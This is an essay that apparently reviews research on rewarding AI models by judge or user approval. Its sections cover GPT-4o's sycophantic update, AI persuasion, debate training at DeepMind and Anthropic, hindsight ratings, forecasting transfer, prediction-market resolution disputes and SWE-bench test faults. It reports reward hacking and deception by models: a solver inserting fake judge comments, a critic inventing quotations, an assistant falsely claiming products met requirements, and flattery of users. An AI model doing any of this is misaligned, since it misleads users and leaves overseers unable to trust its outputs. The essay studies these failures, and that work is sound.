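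ICLR Blogposts doesn't dispute that rewarding human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people. The reviewers say this has already happened in commercial products, but they attribute it to training on feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from training on feedback from paid raters.

### Users and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

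OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour answers that agree with the user. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

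OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and decided to go by the users' reactions. If training rewards a model for pleasing users, their approval shows that the training worked, but it can't show whether the answers became worse.

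The size of the effect is hard to judge from this episode. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the company had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The account also gives no figures for how often the answers were false. The episode does show that rewarding a model based on user ratings can make it more agreeable and its advice worse, even when a company has experts looking for problems.

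### Persuasion without accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, selected answers directly for their effect on people's beliefs. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations about British political issues to predict how much each reply would change the other person's opinion. A second model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the person saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

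Two open models moved opinions 2.3 percentage points more with this selection than without it. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, moved opinions about 9 points instead of about 6, which made it as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Commercial models that companies had already trained extensively gained only 0.6 points on average. The researchers suggest that those models' replies differed less from one another, so the reward model had less to choose from.

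The selected replies from the open models contained more factual claims. Across the study of almost 77,000 people, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Selecting replies didn't change the persuading model's parameters, so the experiment shows the effect of using a judge-belief reward to choose among replies the model would already give. Reinforcement learning could go further by making the model often write replies that it would otherwise hardly ever write.

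In a June 2026 preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a canvasser by 7 pence.

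The AI had an advantage in speed and length. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it and studied its replies. Under those limits, it also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

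The people in these conversations were poor judges of accuracy. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and people were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of its claims were false (correlation 0.05). If developers rewarded a model based on what such people believed, it would gain about as much from making up a fact as from reporting a real one.

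This is still indirect evidence about training, because the researchers told the models to persuade rather than training them to. They also asked people for opinions on policy, with no bonus for being right, whereas a developer can pay raters to check claims and give them more time. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. That would be little help to developers, though, because a reward depends on what the judge believes at the time of judging.

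### A model as the judge

The most direct test of a model judge is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026), which used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train models on difficult competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed throughout and could solve about 66% of the problems by itself. The researchers trained a more capable model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, which started slightly below 66% and soon passed it. They used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR).

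In the simplest setup, the model wrote a solution as the solver. The judge read it and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate setup, the same model also played a critic that attacked the solution before the judge voted. If the solver earned 0.75, for example, the critic earned 0.25.

With the judge alone, the solver's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The solver had learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or the critic. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. It also declared some problems flawed instead of solving them. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

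With a critic, the judge went on telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy on problems outside the training set was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge and the correct answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 0.45

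That percentage is uncertain because it comes from three runs with the judge alone, four with debate and only one with the correct answers. The estimated range for the run with correct answers goes as low as 75.9%, and at that figure debate would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap. The researchers also give a 99.9% probability that the peak with debate was higher than the peak with the judge alone, but admit that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

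Kenton and colleagues consider the two-point gain less important than the fact that accuracy didn't fall afterwards. They found each peak using the correct answers. When training with the judge alone, a developer without those answers wouldn't know when to stop, and could end up with a much worse model even though its reward was the highest yet. Debate removed most of that danger here, but training took longer because the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter for stability and only half of each batch taught the model to solve problems.

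Another experiment supports the idea that rewarding a model for convincing a judge can lead it to tell the truth. The researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers, but still rewarded it for convincing the judge. It learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, reaching almost the same peak accuracy as before. Being right was apparently the easiest way to be convincing, at least at first. With the judge alone, this solver too later learned to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues call the experiment a fairly mild test, because a model that had learned to mislead during training might not stop so easily.

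### What the critic learned

The critic also had an incentive to fool the judge, because it earned its reward only when the judge rejected a solution. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but because of the reward it rarely conceded anything later. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques full of bold type and capital letters, in which the critic told the judge it must reject the solution.

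Long arguments swayed this judge, as they did the people who talked to fast-writing AI. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, all of which kept training stable. But 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters in some way like this.

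Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that developers can tolerate a dishonest critic, because after training they use only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. The solver may still learn to solve the problem even when the critic has badly misled the judge. Suppose the judge rejects 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones, and the solver earns 1 for an accepted solution and 0 for a rejected one. Correct solutions then earn 0.20 on average and wrong ones 0.05, so training still favours correct solutions even though the judge is usually mistaken about them.

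Something similar may have happened in a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy rose, but that the critic exploited the judge with baseless objections and reward hacking grew worse. The judge held up much better in the DeepMind runs.

Kenton and colleagues point to a difference in how hard the problems were for each model. Wells and colleagues' model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of its easier problems and judge solutions to them. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind model still had room to improve at both solving and criticizing. The two studies also used different judges, so we can't tell by comparing them which difference protected the DeepMind judge.

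The strength of the judge mattered. Kenton and colleagues weakened theirs by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. With no critic, the solver fooled this judge very quickly. With a critic, the judge lasted longer, but the critic often made up quotations from the solution and the judge believed them. Letting the solver answer the critic raised accuracy nearly to the level the normal judge reached with a single critique, although the solver used its answer partly to object to the critic in capital letters. An extra round can therefore make up for some of a judge's weakness.

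Two other ways of helping the judge failed. In one, the judge chose between two solutions, much as human raters do in RLHF. The solver learned to exploit this judge faster than the one that read a single solution, because the judge's choice depended on more than correctness. In the other, the solver had to set out its work in short numbered steps, and its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

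The judge could also be hard to convince of the truth. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to train the critic. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they rewarded it for giving the right verdict itself, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge tended not to change its verdict. This slow progress limits how much a better critic could help.

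### Tricks that work on every problem

In the DeepMind experiments, checking for reward hacking by testing whether the reward held up on new problems would have been misleading. With RLVR, the reward was considerably higher on training problems than on new ones. The gap was smaller with a model judge, which makes it look as if the model had learned something more general.

Kenton and colleagues explored this by training on a fifth of the data. The gap between training problems and new ones widened a great deal for RLVR but only a little for the judge. They say they don't yet understand the difference, but tentatively suggest that a comment that fools the judge can work on any problem, whereas a method for solving one kind of problem helps only with similar ones. If they are right, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could affect how a model behaves on all the others.

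Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model trained strongly against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find that source's flaws unless something in the training process prevents it. So far they have shown that debate can prevent this in competition mathematics, where each problem has a definite answer and the researchers could see when the judge was wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect a model judge to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely plausible ones in subjects without definite answers.

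## Whether settled questions can teach a model about unsettled ones

Competition mathematics has answer keys, but people will also want advice from capable AI systems on questions that have none. Someone might ask whether an alliance will survive another thirty years, which long-term strategy a government should adopt, or whether a computer program could be conscious. The answers to such questions come late or never, so outcome rewards seem to apply only to the easier part of the work.

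Evans and colleagues think it is very unclear whether a model would carry good habits over from settled questions to unsettled ones. Suppose one model gives the answer it believes is true, and another gives the answer it expects its checkers to reach. Both earn the same reward as long as the checkers are right. Training on questions that people can check therefore doesn't show a developer which kind of model they have, and the two may behave very differently on questions that nobody can check.

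### Learning from shorter forecasts

Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) divides forecasts by how long they take to settle. For tomorrow's news, AI systems can write, answer and settle enough questions to train a forecaster directly. For events one to twelve months away, Finnveden expects too few results for that, but enough to learn which ways of reasoning work best and teach them to the model. Beyond a year, there would be no results to train on, so developers would have to rely on human feedback.

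Finnveden would get that feedback from the medium-range forecasts. Researchers would study which arguments, and which ways of working with an AI system, lead people to accurate forecasts, then use the same methods to judge longer forecasts. People need to understand these lessons to decide whether they still apply over the longer period. A rule such as "arguments from analogy tend to fail" could help someone assess a forecast for 2050, but a 100,000-word prompt that works for unknown reasons could not. Finnveden also wants a team to try to make the AI subtly misleading. If people then accept terrible forecasts about the coming months, they should assume that a deceptive system could also mislead them about the coming decades.

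Developers could take some long-range outcomes from history. They could train a model only on text written before 1996, have it forecast the next thirty years, and score the forecasts today. Finnveden suggests removing the last 3, 30 or possibly 300 years of training data. Later information could leak in here too, because website owners update old pages. For the longest gaps, developers would also need to add a lot of machine-written text, which could contain information about the present from the models that wrote it.

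### Training the judge on known answers

Developers could instead train the judge on settled questions, then let it score answers to unsettled ones. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports a test of the first step. The researchers took questions about long passages from QuALITY and kept two possible answers to each. One model, the debater, read the passage and wrote an argument for each answer. A second model, the judge, read the arguments but not the passage. A program checked the debater's quotations against the passage, and the researchers instructed the judge to trust only those that matched.

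The debater received a higher reward the more strongly the judge favoured the answer it argued for, which is a judge-belief reward. The judge learned to predict the correct answer from the arguments, with the answer key as its training signal. Both models started as versions of Claude 2 and trained on 1,586 questions.

On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. The researchers also trained a "blind" judge that saw only the question and the two answers. Its accuracy barely changed, from 67.2% to 67.0%, so the first judge had apparently become better at using the arguments, not just at guessing from the wording of the answers. The first judge's accuracy still fell sharply when the debater arguing for the wrong answer was the stronger one, though less than before training. It also showed no clear gain in accuracy when both debaters were stronger,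 a gain that supporters of debate would hope to see.

The new questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so they don't show whether the judge could handle a different subject. A judge that had learned to resist misleading arguments in one subject might still be fooled by those in another. The update proposes a better test, in which researchers would train a judge on several tasks, stop training it, and then train a debater against it on a new task. They would know the answers to the new task but use them only to check the judge's verdicts. The update doesn't report a result. The test would be demanding, since the solver in the DeepMind experiments learned to fool a fixed judge when no critic opposed it.

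The protocol also lets the judge leave a debate undecided if neither side makes a complete case. The judge then doesn't have to guess, but developers who used this option often might get no reward signal on many of the questions they wanted a judge for.

### Why an honest opinion can be a poor reward

Training on an answer key teaches a judge to state its honest opinion about which answer is right, but it may not teach debaters to argue well. Suppose two debaters disagree about the total of a long list of numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. The first debater says the total is 120. The second says it is 118, with 60 from the first half of the list and 58 from the second half.

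If the judge trusts neither debater, the second has only added two more figures that the judge can't check. An honest judge has no reason to change its mind, so the second debater gains nothing by breaking up the sum, which is a skill debate depends on. If the judge has learned that the first debater is usually right, it will believe the total is 120 and treat any objection as a probable lie. Even catching the first debater in a false statement may not help, because the mistake might have nothing to do with the total. In that case the judge keeps its opinion, and the first debater gets no penalty for the falsehood.

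A judge could instead assume that a debater can defend any statement the opponent leaves unchallenged. If the opponent does challenge a statement, the judge could decide the debate on that statement alone. This gives the second debater a reason to break up the sum, because the first must then either accept both halves or dispute one that is easier to check. However, the assumption is false early in training, when debaters don't yet know which statements to challenge. It is also unclear how much a judge can safely infer from knowing that a statement would survive a debate of a certain length.

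In the Anthropic experiment, the debater learned from honest verdicts. It became more convincing, and a reading of about thirty debates suggested that it was finding better evidence. But the debater wrote each argument without seeing the opposing one, and the judge could trust verified quotations from the start. The experiment therefore avoided the conditions in which an honest opinion would be least useful as a reward.

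### Rating advice after seeing what followed

Raters might give better rewards if they knew what happened to people who took a model's advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a shopping assistant. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and works as follows:

1. A simulated customer asks about three products. The assistant can see all their features, but the customer can't.
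2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves without buying anything.
3. A language model simulates the result, such as the customer discovering that a new television lacks the 8K resolution they needed.
4. A rater compares two such episodes, knowing how each turned out, and training favours the assistant's behaviour in the better one.

As a baseline, the researchers trained assistants on ratings given before step 3, as in ordinary RLHF. A large language model played the customer, the rater and the simulator, and produced 10,000 comparisons for training.

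The researchers scored each customer's actual outcome. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,800 when a suitable product was available for $1,500 scored 0.83. A 7-billion-parameter assistant trained on immediate ratings achieved an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers scored −0.71. It had learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't. When the assistant was trained on ratings given with hindsight, satisfaction fell to 0.41, but customers scored 0.18.

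Liang and colleagues then tested another pair of assistants on 200 people. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, which gave the researchers a measure of regret.

| Assistant trained on | First rating | Rating after the result | Customer's score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
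| Ratings with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally at first, so their immediate ratings would hardly have helped a developer choose between them.

The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. With the assistant's own smaller model in place of the large simulator, customers still scored 0.12. A poor simulator makes the reward less accurate without giving the assistant a reason to exaggerate. The assistant can give a customer false hopes, but it can't improve the simulated result in the same way, because the simulator doesn't need to take the assistant's claims into account.

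But the researchers knew every product's features, so the simulator only had to work out the consequences of settled facts. A simulator predicting the results of a pension reform in 2050 would have to guess, and training would reward advice that matched the guess. If the guess reflected a common misconception about pensions, training would reinforce that misconception.

Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much raters can miss if they see only the first N steps after the advice. If each step matters γ times as much as the one before, the unseen steps can change the comparison between two assistants by at most γᴺ⁺¹ of the largest possible difference. After fifty steps, that limit is about 0.5% if γ is 0.9 and about 60% if γ is 0.99. Raters can therefore learn much less from early results when the value of the advice lies mostly in the distant future.

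### Sending some claims to a slower review

A reviewer can sometimes judge a claim more accurately than a user, even without knowing the future, because the reviewer has more time. Evans and colleagues describe a careful review in which people use AI tools, consult outside evidence and hear from the developer before scoring a claim for accuracy. They think this would be feasible for a small fraction of claims. Developers could then train other AI systems to predict the reviewers' scores. Reviewers would treat many of their decisions as provisional, and could reverse a penalty if a claim they had rejected later proved true.

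*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes a related proposal by Evans and colleagues called truthfulness amplification. An evaluator asks the model questions about its own answer, such as whether the user would change their mind after researching the topic for a day. Training could then reward answers that the user would still believe after that research, rather than answers that only sound good at first.

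If reviewers choose claims at random, the model has to treat every claim as one they might review. Suppose a misleading answer earns 0.2 more than an honest one in quick ratings, and reviewers examine 1% of answers and always detect the misleading ones. A penalty of 20 would cancel the advantage on average, and a larger one would make honesty the better choice. Such a penalty would also make the reward noisier, since most misleading answers would still go unpunished and a few would receive a very large penalty.

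For questions that reviewers can't settle, Evans and colleagues suggest penalizing overconfidence while allowing cautious statements on either side. A model would fail if it flatly stated that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment, but pass if it said that minimum wages don't seem to reduce employment much in most places, though many people read the evidence differently. This teaches a model how confidently to speak on open questions, but not which side is right.

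The review still rewards claims according to whether a judge believes them, although the judge is better informed. Evans and colleagues note that it works only while the reviewers understand a subject at least as well as the model does. Once the model understands more than they do, they must either reject claims they can't verify and lose the benefit of its knowledge, or accept them and let it lie freely. Peer prediction is meant to avoid this choice, but developers would still need settled questions to decide which expert to use.

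### How far forecasting skills carry over

Most of the evidence for transfer comes from within forecasting. The models in *FutureWorld* trained only on yes-or-no questions but also improved on questions in other formats. Turtel and colleagues trained on machine-written questions and saw gains on human-written Metaculus questions. But transfer can fail even within forecasting. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training only on questions with open-ended answers, such as a person's name, didn't improve forecasts on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions.

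That study is the best evidence that the benefits can extend beyond forecasting. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 open-ended questions drawn from news articles, plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. For open-ended questions, the model gave an answer and a probability that it was correct. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, an answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05², or 0.0025, on average. Attempting hard questions therefore earned little, and the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding one point for a correct answer raised the expected reward for such a guess to 0.0525, and "Unknown" fell to about 4%.

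After training with the combined reward, the model was also better calibrated on three tests that don't involve forecasting: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), and MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects). Damani and colleagues' models also stayed better calibrated on sets of questions they hadn't been trained on.

The researchers also tested the model on questions that would settle as late as 2028. They couldn't check the answers yet, so they measured whether its forecasts were consistent with each other. For example, if a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, the two forecasts contradict each other, and someone could make a guaranteed profit by betting against them. Training improved the measures based on such bets by 44%, and another group of consistency measures by 19%. Earlier work had found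 that more consistent models also tend to forecast better. Still, a model can be perfectly consistent and wrong, such as when it overestimates economic growth by the same amount in every forecast.

Other evidence suggests that the internal signals of a model's confidence may depend on the subject. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) studied these signals in models' internal computations. When the researchers applied a method for reading the signals in one subject to another subject, calibration improved in some cases but showed no stable trend. The signals carried over between sets of questions that needed similar reasoning, but not reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics. The study didn't test outcome rewards, so it doesn't contradict the calibration gains, but it gives developers a reason to measure calibration separately in each subject.

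Training on settled questions could also make a model worse at unsettled ones. Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for a single result can teach it to rationalize the outcome, and the model may then reason the same way about unsettled questions.

A well-calibrated model may still be dishonest, for example by stating probabilities accurately in a test but flattering a user who asks for advice. Liang and colleagues tested whether the effects of training carried over to other tasks, using models trained only on the shopping task. On TrustLLM, a collection of trustworthiness tests, accuracy in spotting or avoiding invented facts when answering questions was 0.41 for the original model, 0.38 after training on immediate ratings and 0.52 after training with hindsight. A measure of how much answers shifted to suit the user's preferences, where lower is better, was 0.685 for the original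 model, 0.700 with immediate ratings and 0.667 with hindsight. Hindsight improved both scores, but the change in flattery was small.

### Different kinds of truth-seeking

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* looks at transfer more broadly. It defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to question, through reasoning, beliefs it absorbed from its training text. A model trained on sixteenth-century church writings would have needed this ability to take Copernicus seriously. The researchers identified seven ways of failing at it:

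- hiding conceptual confusion behind technical detail
- avoiding answers that might offend
- repeating common wisdom
- favouring what the model already believes
- reasoning towards what the user believes
- holding inconsistent beliefs
- making claims too vague to test

They found promising measures for six of these, all except vagueness. They then trained models to do better on one measure and tested them on others. About half the time, the training made no difference or made the model worse. Only two pairs of measures showed significant transfer, and both involved training and testing in the same subject area. Training on other measures never made forecasts more accurate. The methods that helped had different effects:

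| Method | What improved |
|---|---|
| Rewarding accurate forecasts | Forecasting, consistency between forecasts, and willingness to give unwelcome answers |
| Rewarding consistent answers to conceptual questions | Ability to clear up confusion in such questions |
| Rewarding the model for raising points that people had raised | Several measures, including in other subjects |
| Letting the model answer again after reading its other answers, with no training | Willingness to give unwelcome answers |

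The third method, which doesn't reward outcomes, transferred most widely. The researchers listed the considerations in a human answer and rewarded the model for the share it mentioned, whatever conclusion it reached. The model learned to reason at greater length and think of more considerations, but its judgement didn't obviously improve. Outcome training on forecasts might have improved its judgement, but the two methods worked poorly together when the researchers applied one after the other.

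They also found that accuracy at forecasting didn't correlate with accuracy at predicting how academic papers would fare in review. The comparison was across different sets of instructions, with accuracy for each set averaged over about ten models. Instructions that made models better at forecasting therefore didn't generally make them better at judging research, even though both tasks have known outcomes.

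The researchers describe the study as a starting point, not a conclusive result. Some of its measures also rely on a model as the judge. On difficult conceptual questions, the judge's scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.6, and the researchers don't know whether that correlation would hold if they trained models to score well with the judge.

### When a satisfying answer isn't a true one

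Forethought's later article *AI for AI for Epistemics* distinguishes forecasting from conceptual research. Developers can judge forecasts by their accuracy, so they can probably improve forecasting tools a great deal without much risk of training them towards the wrong goal. Very long-range forecasts are an exception, because their answers are well defined but not yet available. In conceptual research, developers may not even know what a correct answer would look like. A new way of thinking about consciousness can feel clarifying without being right, and people are bad at telling the difference at the time. Rewarding a model for explanations that people find helpful could therefore make it more persuasive without making its explanations more accurate.

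Forethought expects this to matter most when developers try to make such tools very good. A model can be moderately useful in philosophy with the general good sense it picked up from its original training. To go further, developers need a way to tell better answers from worse ones. Without one, progress may stall. A more dangerous outcome would be a flawed reward that worked well enough to produce a powerful and trusted system whose errors nobody could detect. People might then rely on it to decide whether digital minds are conscious, and either neglect beings that can suffer or hand over resources to systems that feel nothing.

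A further difficulty with using AI systems as judges is ensuring that small errors in the first judge shrink as later systems learn from it. Forethought suggests looking for training games where there is good reason to expect more computing power to bring answers closer to the truth. It also calls for theoretical work on what it would mean for a tool to be well calibrated on questions with no clear ground truth.

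## How resolution criteria are written, and what goes wrong

Even a question with a definite answer needs a written rule for deciding what the answer is. Developers who reward a model for forecasting whether a company will sell its bitcoin must specify what counts as a sale, by when, and according to which source. The reward then depends on whether events satisfy the rule as written, which can give a yes or a no when the opposite is the right answer to the question people meant to ask.

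A proper scoring rule doesn't correct for this, because a model gets its best expected score by stating the probability that the resolver will declare the claim true. Suppose a sale has a 30% chance of happening before the deadline, and only two-thirds of such sales would become public by then. If the resolver counts only those public sales, a forecast of 20% has the best expected score, but someone who wants to know whether the sale will happen by the deadline should be told 30%.

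Prediction markets are a good place to look for such gaps, because traders who stand to lose money have a reason to search the rules for another reading. On Polymarket, a Yes share pays $1 if the claim resolves as true and nothing otherwise, so its price is roughly the probability traders give that result. In a note to clients, Galaxy (2026), a digital-asset firm, reported that more than 1,150 Polymarket markets had been disputed in 2026 by early June, more than in all of 2025. We can't work out how often criteria fail from that count without the total number of markets, but the individual disputes are useful examples of what goes wrong.

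### The parts of a criterion

The table below breaks down a Polymarket contract on whether Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy), a company that owns a great deal of bitcoin, would sell any of it. The contract's wording comes from Struct, a website that displays Polymarket's contracts and trades.

| Part | What it settles | In the Strategy contract |
|---|---|---|
| Term | What kind of event counts | Strategy "sells" bitcoin |
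| Threshold | How much is enough | "any" amount |
| Deadline | By when | 11:59 pm Eastern time on the date in the title |
| Source | Which evidence counts | The company's information and blockchain records, with credible reporting as a backup |
| Exceptions | Which borderline cases are in or out | None stated |

### A sale in May, announced in June

Polymarket offered this contract with several deadlines, including 31 May 2026. On 1 June, Strategy disclosed in a filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May, for about $2.5 million. This was only 0.0038% of its holdings, but the contract counted "any" sale, so nobody disputed the amount. The price of a Yes share in the 31 May contract rose from about 10 cents to about 80.

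Polymarket then stated in "additional context" that confirmation after the deadline didn't count. The price fell below one cent within seconds. Traders challenged two proposals to settle the contract as No, so it went to a vote among holders of a digital token, and it settled as No. The contracts for 30 June and 31 December settled as Yes because of the same sale. A model that had given all three a 90% chance would have received a Brier score of 0.81 on the contract that settled as No and 0.01 on each of the others.

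Galaxy calls the added context a retroactive change to the rules. Galaxy held Yes shares, so it had money at stake, but the wording supports its reading, since the rule required a sale by the deadline and didn't mention disclosure. The best argument for No is that nobody can settle a market on information that didn't exist at the deadline, but, as Galaxy points out, the original rules didn't include that principle. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reduces the dispute to whether selling in May requires public disclosure in May.

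One more sentence could have answered that. Another Polymarket contract covered whether the US would announce a date or place for signing a deal with Iran. According to Struct, a signing without a qualifying announcement doesn't count under the contract's rules. That wording makes clear that the contract is about an announcement rather than a signing, so a forecaster can allow for the difference.

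### Whether dancing is performing

In February 2026 the rapper Cardi B appeared briefly in the Super Bowl halftime show, dancing and mouthing lyrics without a microphone. Traders had exchanged about $57 million in contracts on whether she would "perform", according to the law firm Steptoe. Polymarket counted her presence on stage as a performance and settled its contract as Yes.

Kalshi, a rival platform, had a rulebook that excluded dancing or appearing on stage without singing or playing an instrument. But viewers couldn't tell whether she had sung, so Kalshi used a clause that gives it discretion in ambiguous cases and paid both sides at the last traded price, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No.

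If a developer used Kalshi's settlement as a training label, a model would get its best Brier score by forecasting 26%. The label would be the traders' opinion, so training would reward the model for predicting what they believed.

### When peace counts as permanent

Polymarket also offered contracts on whether the US and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal", one with a deadline of 15 June 2026. To qualify, an agreement had to state explicitly that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or otherwise clearly signal a lasting end to them. Temporary agreements didn't count. On 15 June the two governments announced a memorandum of understanding.

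Traders who had bet on Yes pointed to official statements describing a permanent end to military operations. Their opponents replied that negotiations were continuing and nobody had signed a final document (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*). The agreement also included a 60-day ceasefire. Two days after the deadline, President Trump told reporters that the US would go back to bombing if he didn't like the memorandum. *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (The Block, 2026) reported that more than 99% of the voting power favoured Yes while voting was still open.

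Nobody could know on 15 June whether the peace would last, so the rules based the resolution on the wording of an agreement, which a resolver could check at once. Someone who expected the two governments to proclaim a permanent peace and resume fighting a month later should have forecast Yes. A model trained on many contracts like this would learn to predict proclamations. Polymarket later opened a contract on whether the two sides would physically sign the deal by 30 June. A signature is easier to verify than a lasting peace, but it is even further from what most people want to know.

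### Writing better rules

Galaxy recommends fixing the criteria when a market opens, stating whether the event or its confirmation has to meet the deadline, and forbidding later clarifications that change this. Steptoe advises platforms to define key terms, name the deciding sources in advance, and test a draft against unlikely cases such as surprise appearances. Developers writing training questions could do the same. These precautions would probably have prevented the Strategy dispute. The dispute over Cardi B's appearance might have happened anyway, since Kalshi had foreseen silent dancing and still couldn't apply its rule. Fixed rules also prevent a platform from correcting a literal reading that nobody intended.

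Developers need thousands of questions, so they are likely to have models write most of them. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this in stages. One model reads a news article or company report, searches the web and drafts rough questions, and another adds precise criteria. Separate models then check whether each question is worth forecasting, whether it is ambiguous, and whether a program with web access could settle it. Without the web search, the models proposed questions such as whether a space mission would fly in 2025 when the agency had already moved it to 2026.

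The system drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499, or about 11%. When an expert settled a random 100 of these, three had no valid answer. For two, the named source had never published the required data, and for the third, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions would need cancelling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions. With only 100 checked, the true figure could be from 1% to 8%, so the system's advantage isn't certain.

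An easy way to avoid doubtful criteria is to use regularly published numbers. ForecastBench, a widely used forecasting test, takes many of its questions from such sources and follows fixed templates, such as whether a share price will be higher on one date than on another. In one count, 3,220 of its 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts. Criteria like these are hard to dispute, but they limit a model's practice to things that somebody already tracks.

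### Software tests as criteria

When developers train a model to write code by RLVR, the tests are the resolution criteria. Two audits of SWE-bench show that such tests have the same weaknesses as a contract. Each SWE-bench task comes from a problem that someone reported in an open-source project and someone else later fixed. The model sees the report and the unfixed code, but not the tests. Its code must pass tests that failed before the original fix and tests that confirm everything else still works. OpenAI audited SWE-bench as a measure of ability, but a developer could use the same tests as a reward.

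In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers check each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, which it named SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second look at 138 of those, all of which its model o3 had failed to solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentioned, so a solution that used another name failed.
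- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task hadn't requested. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had repaired three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed, so the rate for all 500 is probably lower. Still, 59.4% of the 138 tasks it picked is 82, which means at least 16% of the collection was faulty even though three experts had approved every task.

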